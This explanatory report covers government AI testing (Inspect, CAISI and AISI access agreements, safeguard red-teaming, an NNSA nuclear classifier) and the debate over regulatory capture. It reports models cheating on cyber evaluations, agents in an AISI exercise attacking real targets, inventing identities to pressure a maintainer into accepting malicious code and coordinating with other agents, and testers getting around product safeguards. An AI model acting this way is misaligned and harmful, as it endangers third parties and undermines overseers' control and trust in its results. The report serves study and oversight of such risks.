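The documentation for AISI's *Inspect* includes an example based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one question, Chloe moves some boots from the bathtub to the pantry after Jackson has left, and the model has to say where the boots were at the start. The model is prompted to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its answer. An AI model then marks the result. To test a rival company's model, a researcher changes the model's name in one command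 and keeps the same questions and procedure, which makes the two scores easier to compare.

Logs have become more important as developers have turned models into agents, which take many steps by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods would check only whether the booking was correct, so they would miss a huge mistake made along the way. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who kept only the final scores would have counted some of that cheating as skill.

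### How much a score means

Suppose a model solves 62 of 100 tasks. Its score is 62%, but those 100 tasks are only a sample of the ones the testers could have set, and another hundred would have given a slightly different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 52% to 72%. If a law applied to models that could solve at least 60% of such tasks, the agency could not confidently say whether the law covered this one. It also could not confidently say that a rival model that solved 70% of the tasks was better at them. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 6.7 points if the results are independent, so an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

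Narrowing the confidence interval to plus or minus three percentage points would take about 1,000 tasks. A realistic hacking exercise can take experts a long time to write, so governments and developers have good reason to pool their tasks.

The formula only accounts for chance in the choice of tasks. Testers also have to decide how much computing power an agent may use on each attempt, and AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both how capable models appeared and how fast they appeared to be improving. Two agencies could each run thousands of tasks, get narrow intervals, and still disagree because they had set different limits. Shared software makes it easy to use the same limit, but it doesn't determine which limit is right, so the agencies' results could agree and still be wrong.

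### Who uses Inspect and who writes it

Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software, according to AISI. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has built its testing platform on top of Inspect, and other governments have also adopted Inspect. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, requires anyone submitting a test to AISI's collection on autonomous systems to build it in Inspect.

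A companion project, Inspect Evals, collects ready-made tests. AISI started it with two outside organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It launched in November 2024 with dozens of tests and had more than 200 by June 2026, on subjects including coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect. Allaire, who created it, wrote in 2024 that the contributors included other governments' institutes and frontier developers, so some of the companies AISI tests have helped write its testing software. This is probably less of a problem than it sounds, because the code is public and rivals could find any change a company made to flatter its own models. A company could more plausibly gain by influencing which tests people write, and making the code public doesn't prevent that.

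In June 2026 AISI also published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to everything a testing body needs around Inspect. It has five layers:

1. *Evaluate* covers the tests themselves.
2. *Isolate* covers how to contain a model, with stronger barriers for riskier work.
3. *Connect* covers the link between researchers and the companies' models, including records of each request and control of the cost.
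4. *Run* covers the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with.
5. *Scale* covers the use of supercomputers to run the largest open-weight models.

AISI suggests that organisations could use the guide for "building their own AISI". It showed the Playbook to other governments in Seoul that July, at a meeting of an international network of institutes. The network has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the European Union and the United States (AISI, 2026). A country with no frontier developer of its own probably can't afford to test models seriously without borrowing these resources.

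But once a test is widely available, its questions and answers end up in developers' training data, and scores rise without a matching gain in ability. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, made this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and kept the data private. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and mostly answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

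So the sensible arrangement is to share the software and keep the most important questions secret, although outsiders still won't be able to review those questions.

### What developers hand over

What an agency gets from an agreement is mostly the things that customers never see.

Developers give government testers access to unreleased models, which leaves time to fix problems before the public uses them. They also supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. If a model refuses to help with a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguards work but not what information the model could provide without them. Someone who later gets around the safeguards, or steals the model and retrains it, will have access to that information.

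OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes much deeper access. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor users. It also switched off particular defences so that testers could examine the others, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports similar access for government testers, who could see the scores that Anthropic's filters gave to each attempted attack.

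Both companies also gave a lot of staff time. OpenAI's technical staff met AISI about once a week between May and August 2025 and built special configurations for it. Anthropic was in daily contact with the government teams at critical moments. No agency could easily replace this help, because the developers know how their safeguards work, and testers without that knowledge have to search blindly for weak points.

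Sharing access also creates security risks. Each new tester gives a spy or thief another way in, and an unprotected version of an unreleased model is one of the most valuable things they could steal. Louise Marie Hurel and two colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined how outside evaluators get into frontier models. They found that access varied enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, with no common framework, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

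### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In return, the institute would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

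These agreements continued after the administration that made them left office. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms.

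By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the companies had not yet released, according to NIST. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secrets about weapons or foreign hackers that they cannot show a company. Experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which focuses on national security, so a small office can borrow a nuclear physicist for the few weeks a year when it needs one.

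Forty evaluations is a respectable number for an office of this size, but the count doesn't measure how thorough the tests were or whether anyone changed a decision because of them.

### The British agreements

AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI on safeguards. It extended its partnership with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum in December 2025, and announced one with Microsoft on the same day that CAISI announced its own. The British agreements cover more than national security. Its agreement with Microsoft includes research on how society can withstand the effects of AI, and in February 2026 AISI began working with ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, on the security and social effects of voice systems.

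AISI publishes much of what it finds, including results unfavorable to developers. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other programs rely on, more often than the company's earlier models had. AISI published this even though it depended on OpenAI's goodwill for much of its access. This case is evidence against the claim that voluntary access always keeps evaluators quiet. It can't prove that goodwill never affects what AISI writes, since outsiders don't see the findings it leaves out.

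### What the testing has fixed

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found that combining them with another technique let it take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but did its attack testing on the released version, so customers were probably already using the product when OpenAI fixed it.

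AISI's work on biological misuse began earlier, with prototypes of the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI attacked the prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger, and finding a general way around them took sophisticated methods that would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

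Before and after release, government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's filters for preventing misuse of Claude. One discovery led the company to redesign the system because a simple patch would have left similar weaknesses in place.

These accounts are detailed enough to make the repairs credible. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also supports them, although all the parties had reason to present the partnership as a success. How much the government added is less clear, because OpenAI's safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and its own staff or a paid outsider might have found some of the same problems. The repairs also made products safer to sell, which a developer wants anyway. None of these accounts describes a government test that led a company to cancel or delay a release. Such a case would better show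 how the arrangement works when the government and the company want different things.

### A filter that neither side could have built alone

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. It then worked with Anthropic on a classifier, a program that distinguishes conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or homework.

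The NNSA knew which questions should worry people but couldn't share much of that knowledge because it was secret, and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations because it had to protect their privacy. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy low enough for Anthropic to see, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The company then invented test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels and suggested improvements.

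In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms, and Anthropic gives its overall accuracy as 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas almost no real conversations are. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were just over 300 prompts, so only about 80 can have been harmless. With no false alarms in about 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3% or 4%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

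Some false alarms did appear when Anthropic began using the classifier on real traffic. It flagged people who were discussing news from the Middle East, and a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. The published figures leave its performance on real traffic uncertain, but the method worked well as a way around both sides' secrecy. Anthropic said it would offer the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' industry body. This is perhaps the best single example for defenders of cooperation, because a law requiring Anthropic to build such a filter would not have given it the knowledge of what to look for.

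### When AISI's own test went wrong

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been running hacking exercises in simulated networks, and some of the AI agents had started to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account.

The exercise involved seven models and 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering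 to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no real-world harm. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they did not break out of their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs, so the mistake doesn't fully explain their behavior.

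The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs with other models. These counts shouldn't be treated as rates of misbehaviour, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent and some runs influenced later ones. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

Critics of cooperation can reasonably cite this incident. AISI got powerful models with their protections off, connected them to the internet and had no system monitoring the test as it ran. It admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also says its choices were common practice among evaluators, which points to a risk of sharing methods, since evaluators can adopt each other's bad practices along with the software. A government that asks for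 this kind of access needs security strong enough to contain the models it tests.

Defenders of shared access can point out that nobody would have known about this behaviour without it. AISI published its own mistakes, named the two companies' models and told GitHub, where much of the activity took place. It is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and will check that the intended solution to each task works. It also plans an outside review by METR, although METR is a heavy user of Inspect.

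### What stays private and what a company can refuse

The American announcements leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the arrangement, including which models CAISI has tested, how long it gets with each, what every developer must supply and what happens when a test goes badly. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the announcement of the May 2026 agreements from its website that month without explanation.

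In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), where he asked the administration to let the centre publish its research where possible and praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had still not resumed the reports. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

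Some of CAISI's work is still public. It worked with Britain's AISI on an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which AISI published in July. In November it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much better people do a task with AI than without it. So Americans can still read about their government's methods, but they have to look elsewhere for results on American models. Car buyers are better informed, because federal researchers crash-test cars and share the data with the public.

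Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report on how to defeat a biological safeguard would help people who want to cause harm, and companies would share less if the report might reveal their trade secrets. But an agency could publish a score, its uncertainty and whether the developer fixed the problem without revealing those details. One argument for common tools is that they make results comparable, but this benefits the public much less if only the government can compare them.

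The companies have just as much freedom, because the 2024 memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*) and AISI has no power to demand a model. A developer can therefore withhold a model, provide only the version with its safeguards on, allow three days for a test that needs three weeks, or release the model whatever the testers find. It can also withdraw altogether, and the agency would then have to test the model as a customer after release, without the developer's help.

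## The view that leading developers want rules that shut out rivals

Binding rules would take away much of the leading AI developers' freedom, yet the heads of these companies keep asking for them. Many investors and start-up founders think this is because the rules would hurt the leaders' rivals more. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said its lobbying threatened American start-ups, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). Five months earlier, he had agreed that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry, but he saw no evidence for the level of alarm and suspected "an agenda".

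Sacks was alleging what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. The argument can hold even if nobody is lying about the danger, but it assumes that audits and licences burden large firms less than small ones, that leaders gain when the firms behind them slow down, and that a government-approved agreement on pace would work like a cartel.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The usual name for this kind of argument, "bootleggers and Baptists", comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 used the example of laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close on Sundays. The two groups did not have to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had money to support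 it. Yandle thought that a rule with both kinds of support was especially likely to pass and to last.

The bootleggers did not want people to stop drinking, though. A ban on Sunday sales suits both groups, but only the Baptists gain from funding police to catch illegal sellers. Someone who suspects that a developer supports an AI law to shut out rivals should likewise look for terms that burden those rivals without reducing the danger.

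The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in 2023. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI threatened humanity. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation left a few government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source software. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same comparison about Amodei's 2026 proposals. It accepts that he may have some benevolent intentions, which does not weaken the argument because one person can be both Baptist and bootlegger.

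### Who can afford an audit

Erick Erickson wrote in a September 2026 Townhall column that "audits are fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot." Suppose an audit and the staff to handle it cost $20 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is 0.04% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion and 4% for one that earns $500 million. Similarly, a three-month wait for approval would lose a rich company some sales, but it would use up half the money of a startup with six months of cash.

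In August 2026, Sacks attacked the idea of a FINRA-style body for AI as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would queue for their tests, that this would slow American companies "horribly" and that China would win. He called the result "pure regulatory capture". But a queue that held up every American developer would hold up Anthropic too, so his complaint isn't evidence that Anthropic would benefit, though it may be a good argument against pre-release testing.

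Erickson assumes that start-ups would have to pass the same approval process as Anthropic, but Anthropic's framework would exempt nearly all of them. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers only companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Erickson thinks Meta is the most exposed competitor, but he also says it made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could presumably pay for an audit.

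A narrower version of the argument still holds. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, says that rules aimed only at companies with "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and shut out others, as Freedom Bunker reported. Such rules could hold back a well-funded challenger that has just crossed the threshold where they apply. It would start paying for compliance as it became a serious competitor, possibly before it had much revenue. On the numbers above, the audit would add 2% to a $1 billion research budget, a real cost but probably a small one compared with the price of chips. A long wait for approval, or a test that only an established developer knew how to pass, would be a much more effective barrier.

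### The exchange of September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. Its passages on cooperation between competitors caused the most suspicion. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. For antitrust reasons, he wanted the government to mediate or at least enable the companies' discussions, and he suggested a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. He thought regulating every American frontier company would work best, because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

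His competitors responded within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis also expressed support, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. President Trump dismissed the warnings and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins".

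Altman and Musk voiced support, but neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting, the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. Musk named no policy. He also had a business reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes.

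On 13 September Sacks, who by then chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered the call for a slowdown with "go ahead", in a post that Townhall (2026) reprinted. "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman, arguing that their companies had a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and capability. He said they could slow down without anybody's permission if their unreleased models frightened them.

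The rest of the post listed things he wanted them to stop pretending, including that antitrust law "has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He also denied that they needed an approval process that superseded product liability, that METR was an independent evaluator, or that anyone had to police competitors who weren't at the frontier. He thought slowing down was in their interest anyway, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge lawsuits and customers want predictable products. If they made their preferred regulations a condition of slowing down, he said, it would look like blackmail. If they refused to act alone, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a stunt for the election season.

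Sacks is right that no law stops either company from slowing down by itself, and Altman more or less conceded this. Anthropic's six-week postponement in November shows that a company can do it. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, which is why Amodei wanted coordination. Sacks wanted the two companies "to agree not to build" superintelligence. Antitrust law may forbid such an agreement, so he was recommending what he had accused them of wanting.

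He had a stronger point when he asked why the rules must cover companies that are far behind. If the leaders' advantage is as large as he says, those companies pose little danger today. They would matter more after a long slowdown, once they had caught up.

### How a safety agreement could work as a cartel

Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend an extra $10 billion on a faster next model. If only one spends the money, it takes $15 billion of profit from the other. If both spend it, neither gains customers and each is $10 billion poorer.

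| | The other holds back | The other spends |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −$15 billion |
| **Spend** | +$5 billion | −$10 billion |

Each developer is $5 billion better off spending, whatever the other does. So both spend, and both end up worse off than if neither had. An agreement to hold back would save each $10 billion, but each could still gain $5 billion by secretly breaking it. A third company could also ignore the agreement and take customers from both. A cartel therefore needs ways to catch cheats and control outsiders.

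The American Conservative compares the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan to the publication of railway rates in the nineteenth century. Railway cartels kept collapsing because members gave customers secret rebates, so the railways lobbied for published rates, which made the rebates easy to spot. The magazine argues that regulating every frontier company would also deal with companies that stayed outside a cartel. It also cites Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who proposed during the Great Depression that trade associations should keep prices up with government help. His plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, which approved industry codes that were exempt from antitrust law.

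The developers have costs they would like to cut. Erickson's column says OpenAI is on track to lose about $14 billion this year. A slowdown would let the leaders spend less on the race without fearing that a more aggressive rival would overtake them.

This is the strongest part of the case against the developers, because the mechanism makes sense and doesn't depend on anyone's character. Its weakness is that the safety argument has the same structure. Even if racing is dangerous, each developer has a reason to race, and an agreement to stop would need inspectors and have to cover every developer. An agreement with inspectors could therefore be either a cartel or a safety agreement.

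The subject of the agreement is more informative. The railways and Swope wanted higher prices. Amodei's waiver would cover conversations about safety, and it would be much harder to defend if it also let companies discuss prices, customers or how many data centres to build. Even with a well-drafted waiver, customers would wait longer for better models. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they don't oppose safety talks, and they offer their own way to structure them.

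### Whether a slowdown protects the leader

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a parody in which Amodei argues for a law to "slow the pace of my competitors enough for Anthropic to stay ahead". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. But it's far from obvious that slowing a race helps the leader.

Erickson puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a leader and a follower are four months apart and each needs six months to build a new generation. If a rule makes both wait an extra three months, the follower stays four months behind, but the leader has the better model for four months out of every nine, down from four out of every six. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, as in Anthropic's own 14-day version, the follower can skip it, and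 the gap shrinks to one month after a single generation. A fixed ceiling on capability would be even worse for the leader, because everyone else could eventually reach it.

A leading developer gains if a rule is harder for its rivals to satisfy than for itself. Whether the rule slows rivals therefore depends on the details of the tests, and developers of open-weight models have the most reason to worry about those tests.

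### The open-weight developers' objection

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such models are often free, which makes it hard for companies that charge for access to compete with them. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture.

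LeCun's criticism had not softened by 22 November 2026, when he wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026). He compared this to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing in Arabic script, though NDTV notes that historians dispute how far those restrictions went.

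The argument became urgent in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the leading American ones, and Washington considered restrictions. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, a start-up lobby, said in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote an open letter against "premature restrictions". According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that did not.

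Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models a public good as long as they lacked dangerous capabilities, and asked for the same mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The same test can affect open and closed models very differently. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a sensible tester would judge it with the safeguards off. Of two models with the same knowledge of biology, only the closed one might pass. For the most capable open models, a testing law could therefore amount to a ban.

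Whether that would be capture depends on how dangerous the models are. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, the law would treat open and closed models differently because they pose different risks. Amodei thinks attackers would have a large advantage in biology, since making a pathogen could be quick and building defences could take years. Open models also have security benefits that he may underrate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a commercial model's safeguards prevented Hugging Face from using that model to investigate, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. The law would preserve most of these benefits if it set a high threshold for dangerous capability, but a low threshold would justify much of LeCun's suspicion.

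The general theory doesn't easily explain the list of signatories. OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models and compete directly with open ones, yet both signed a letter defending open models. Signing a letter commits a company to little, but the leading developers evidently don't act as one bloc on this issue.

### From motive to effect

Critics have plenty of evidence that Anthropic had something to gain in September, but it suggests a different motive from shutting out rivals. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and TheWrap quotes the analyst Carolina Milanesi as saying that investors were being asked to pay for its "safety credibility". A company can earn a reputation for caution by publishing an essay, even if no law follows.

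Amodei's concern also predates his financial interest, since he dates his work on AI risk to 2016 in his November essay, long before Anthropic existed. That makes him more likely to be sincere, although a sincere person can still ask for a rule that crushes competitors. It is also possible for a cynical company to support a rule that the public badly needs. Erickson had Anthropic's own model, Claude, write nearly all of his column, and Claude concluded that this was a campaign for regulatory capture. That is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because Erickson had asked the chatbot to connect the threads.

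The rules a company proposes are better evidence of whether it wants to shut out rivals. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It also gave some members of Congress a draft bill, which leaked in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only through a federal judge, and only to prevent a catastrophe. A company that wanted the government to keep its rivals out would be unlikely to make that power so hard to use. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks the draft put the company's business interests first, but he complains that the rules were too weak.

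Erickson had also stressed that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more harm. Amodei addressed that omission in November, when he insisted that compliance should be no defence against lawsuits. He added that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be "free to go further in most areas", in passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Both positions are hard to reconcile with the cartel theory, because a cartel would want immunity from lawsuits and a single national rule that no state could tighten.

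They are also newer than the draft bill, which would have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said in October that the company would revise that part to give states a clearer role, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Amodei's November position will be stronger evidence once the company has defended it in negotiations over a real bill.

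A critic could use even this position against him. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from Andreessen's investment firm a16z, argues that state AI laws burden small developers, including some with no ties to the states concerned. On that reasoning, letting states go further would create another barrier to entry. AEI's *The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes* says that liability rules written specifically for AI would also favour well-resourced organisations over start-ups. If a federal rule, fifty state rules and the courts all help large firms, Noll's objection to searching for winners applies, and the useful comparison is between the harm a rule prevents and how much it reduces competition.

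### Who gains from the charge of capture

Companies that want no rules can also benefit from accusations of capture. They can claim that supporters of regulation are trying to corner the market, which sounds much better than asking not to be regulated. Some writers on AI call this tactic "reverse regulatory capture". It works best on people who distrust big companies and might otherwise have supported regulation.

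Most of the prominent critics have something at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that would have to comply with new rules. Sacks is a venture capitalist and advises a president who opposes binding oversight. LeCun made his first accusations while working for Meta, which was giving its models away, and he now has his own AI company, AMI Labs (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models. China's *Global Times* also criticised Amodei's plan, calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

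None of this proves the critics wrong, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't prove Amodei wrong. LeCun's low estimate of the danger may also be sincere, and if he is right, most of the proposed rules would have costs and hardly any benefits. Much of the quarrel over motives is really about how dangerous the models are.

People who distrust the leading developers don't necessarily want lighter rules. Karpf thinks Amodei has far too much power and doubts that the industry should police itself. He also thinks that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that regulation can change what they have an incentive to build.

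## The view that developers weaken the rules meant for them

Many academics and civil-society groups share Karpf's distrust of the leading developers. They expect industry influence to produce weak, late or voluntary rules, which would be corrosive capture. In July 2025 more than 90 American organisations launched a rival to President Trump's AI plan. They complained, in Public Citizen's *People’s AI Action Plan Launches*, that "Big Tech interests" wrote the official plan to promote AI "that's used on us, not by us".

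Companies' submissions on that plan partly fit the complaint. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that the private sector broadly wanted light regulation but was far from unanimous. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three would also help a company that wanted to keep rivals out, so we can't tell from them which kind of capture to expect.

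### What seventeen interviews found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who follow AI policy closely, mostly experts based in the United States. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

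One interview study sorted the outcomes that might count as capture into three groups: the content of the rules, their enforcement, and the structure of the institutions in charge. Interviewees talked mainly about content, and most feared weak rules or none at all. A law might contain weak requirements, exempt particular companies, or move duties from a model's developer to the businesses that use it. It might also serve one public goal at the expense of others.

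Interviewees mentioned enforcement less often, since there was little AI law to enforce. One said Facebook had been able to let advertisers target housing adverts by race, in some cases for around ten years, because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. Each year without enforcement made the practice look more normal. No interviewee thought companies were trying to reshape the institutions themselves.

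Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of them said developers weren't yet seeking barriers to entry because they hadn't turned their models into successful products, a reason that no longer holds. Another thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

The interviewers showed each expert a list of channels of influence, invited additions, and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

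| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, hold dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence the researchers officials rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
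| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship and relationships | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt the rule-making process | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

These numbers measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changes policy. For example, a single large donation could change policy more than many dinners do.

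The experts disagreed about the "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one once rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who joined the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for looser European rules.

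Wei and colleagues also report that most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. People who cite the study as proof of capture tend to leave this out.

### How a company sets the agenda

Agenda-setting works best before anyone has drafted a law. One interviewee thought this stage was potentially the most important because it determines what the law will look like.

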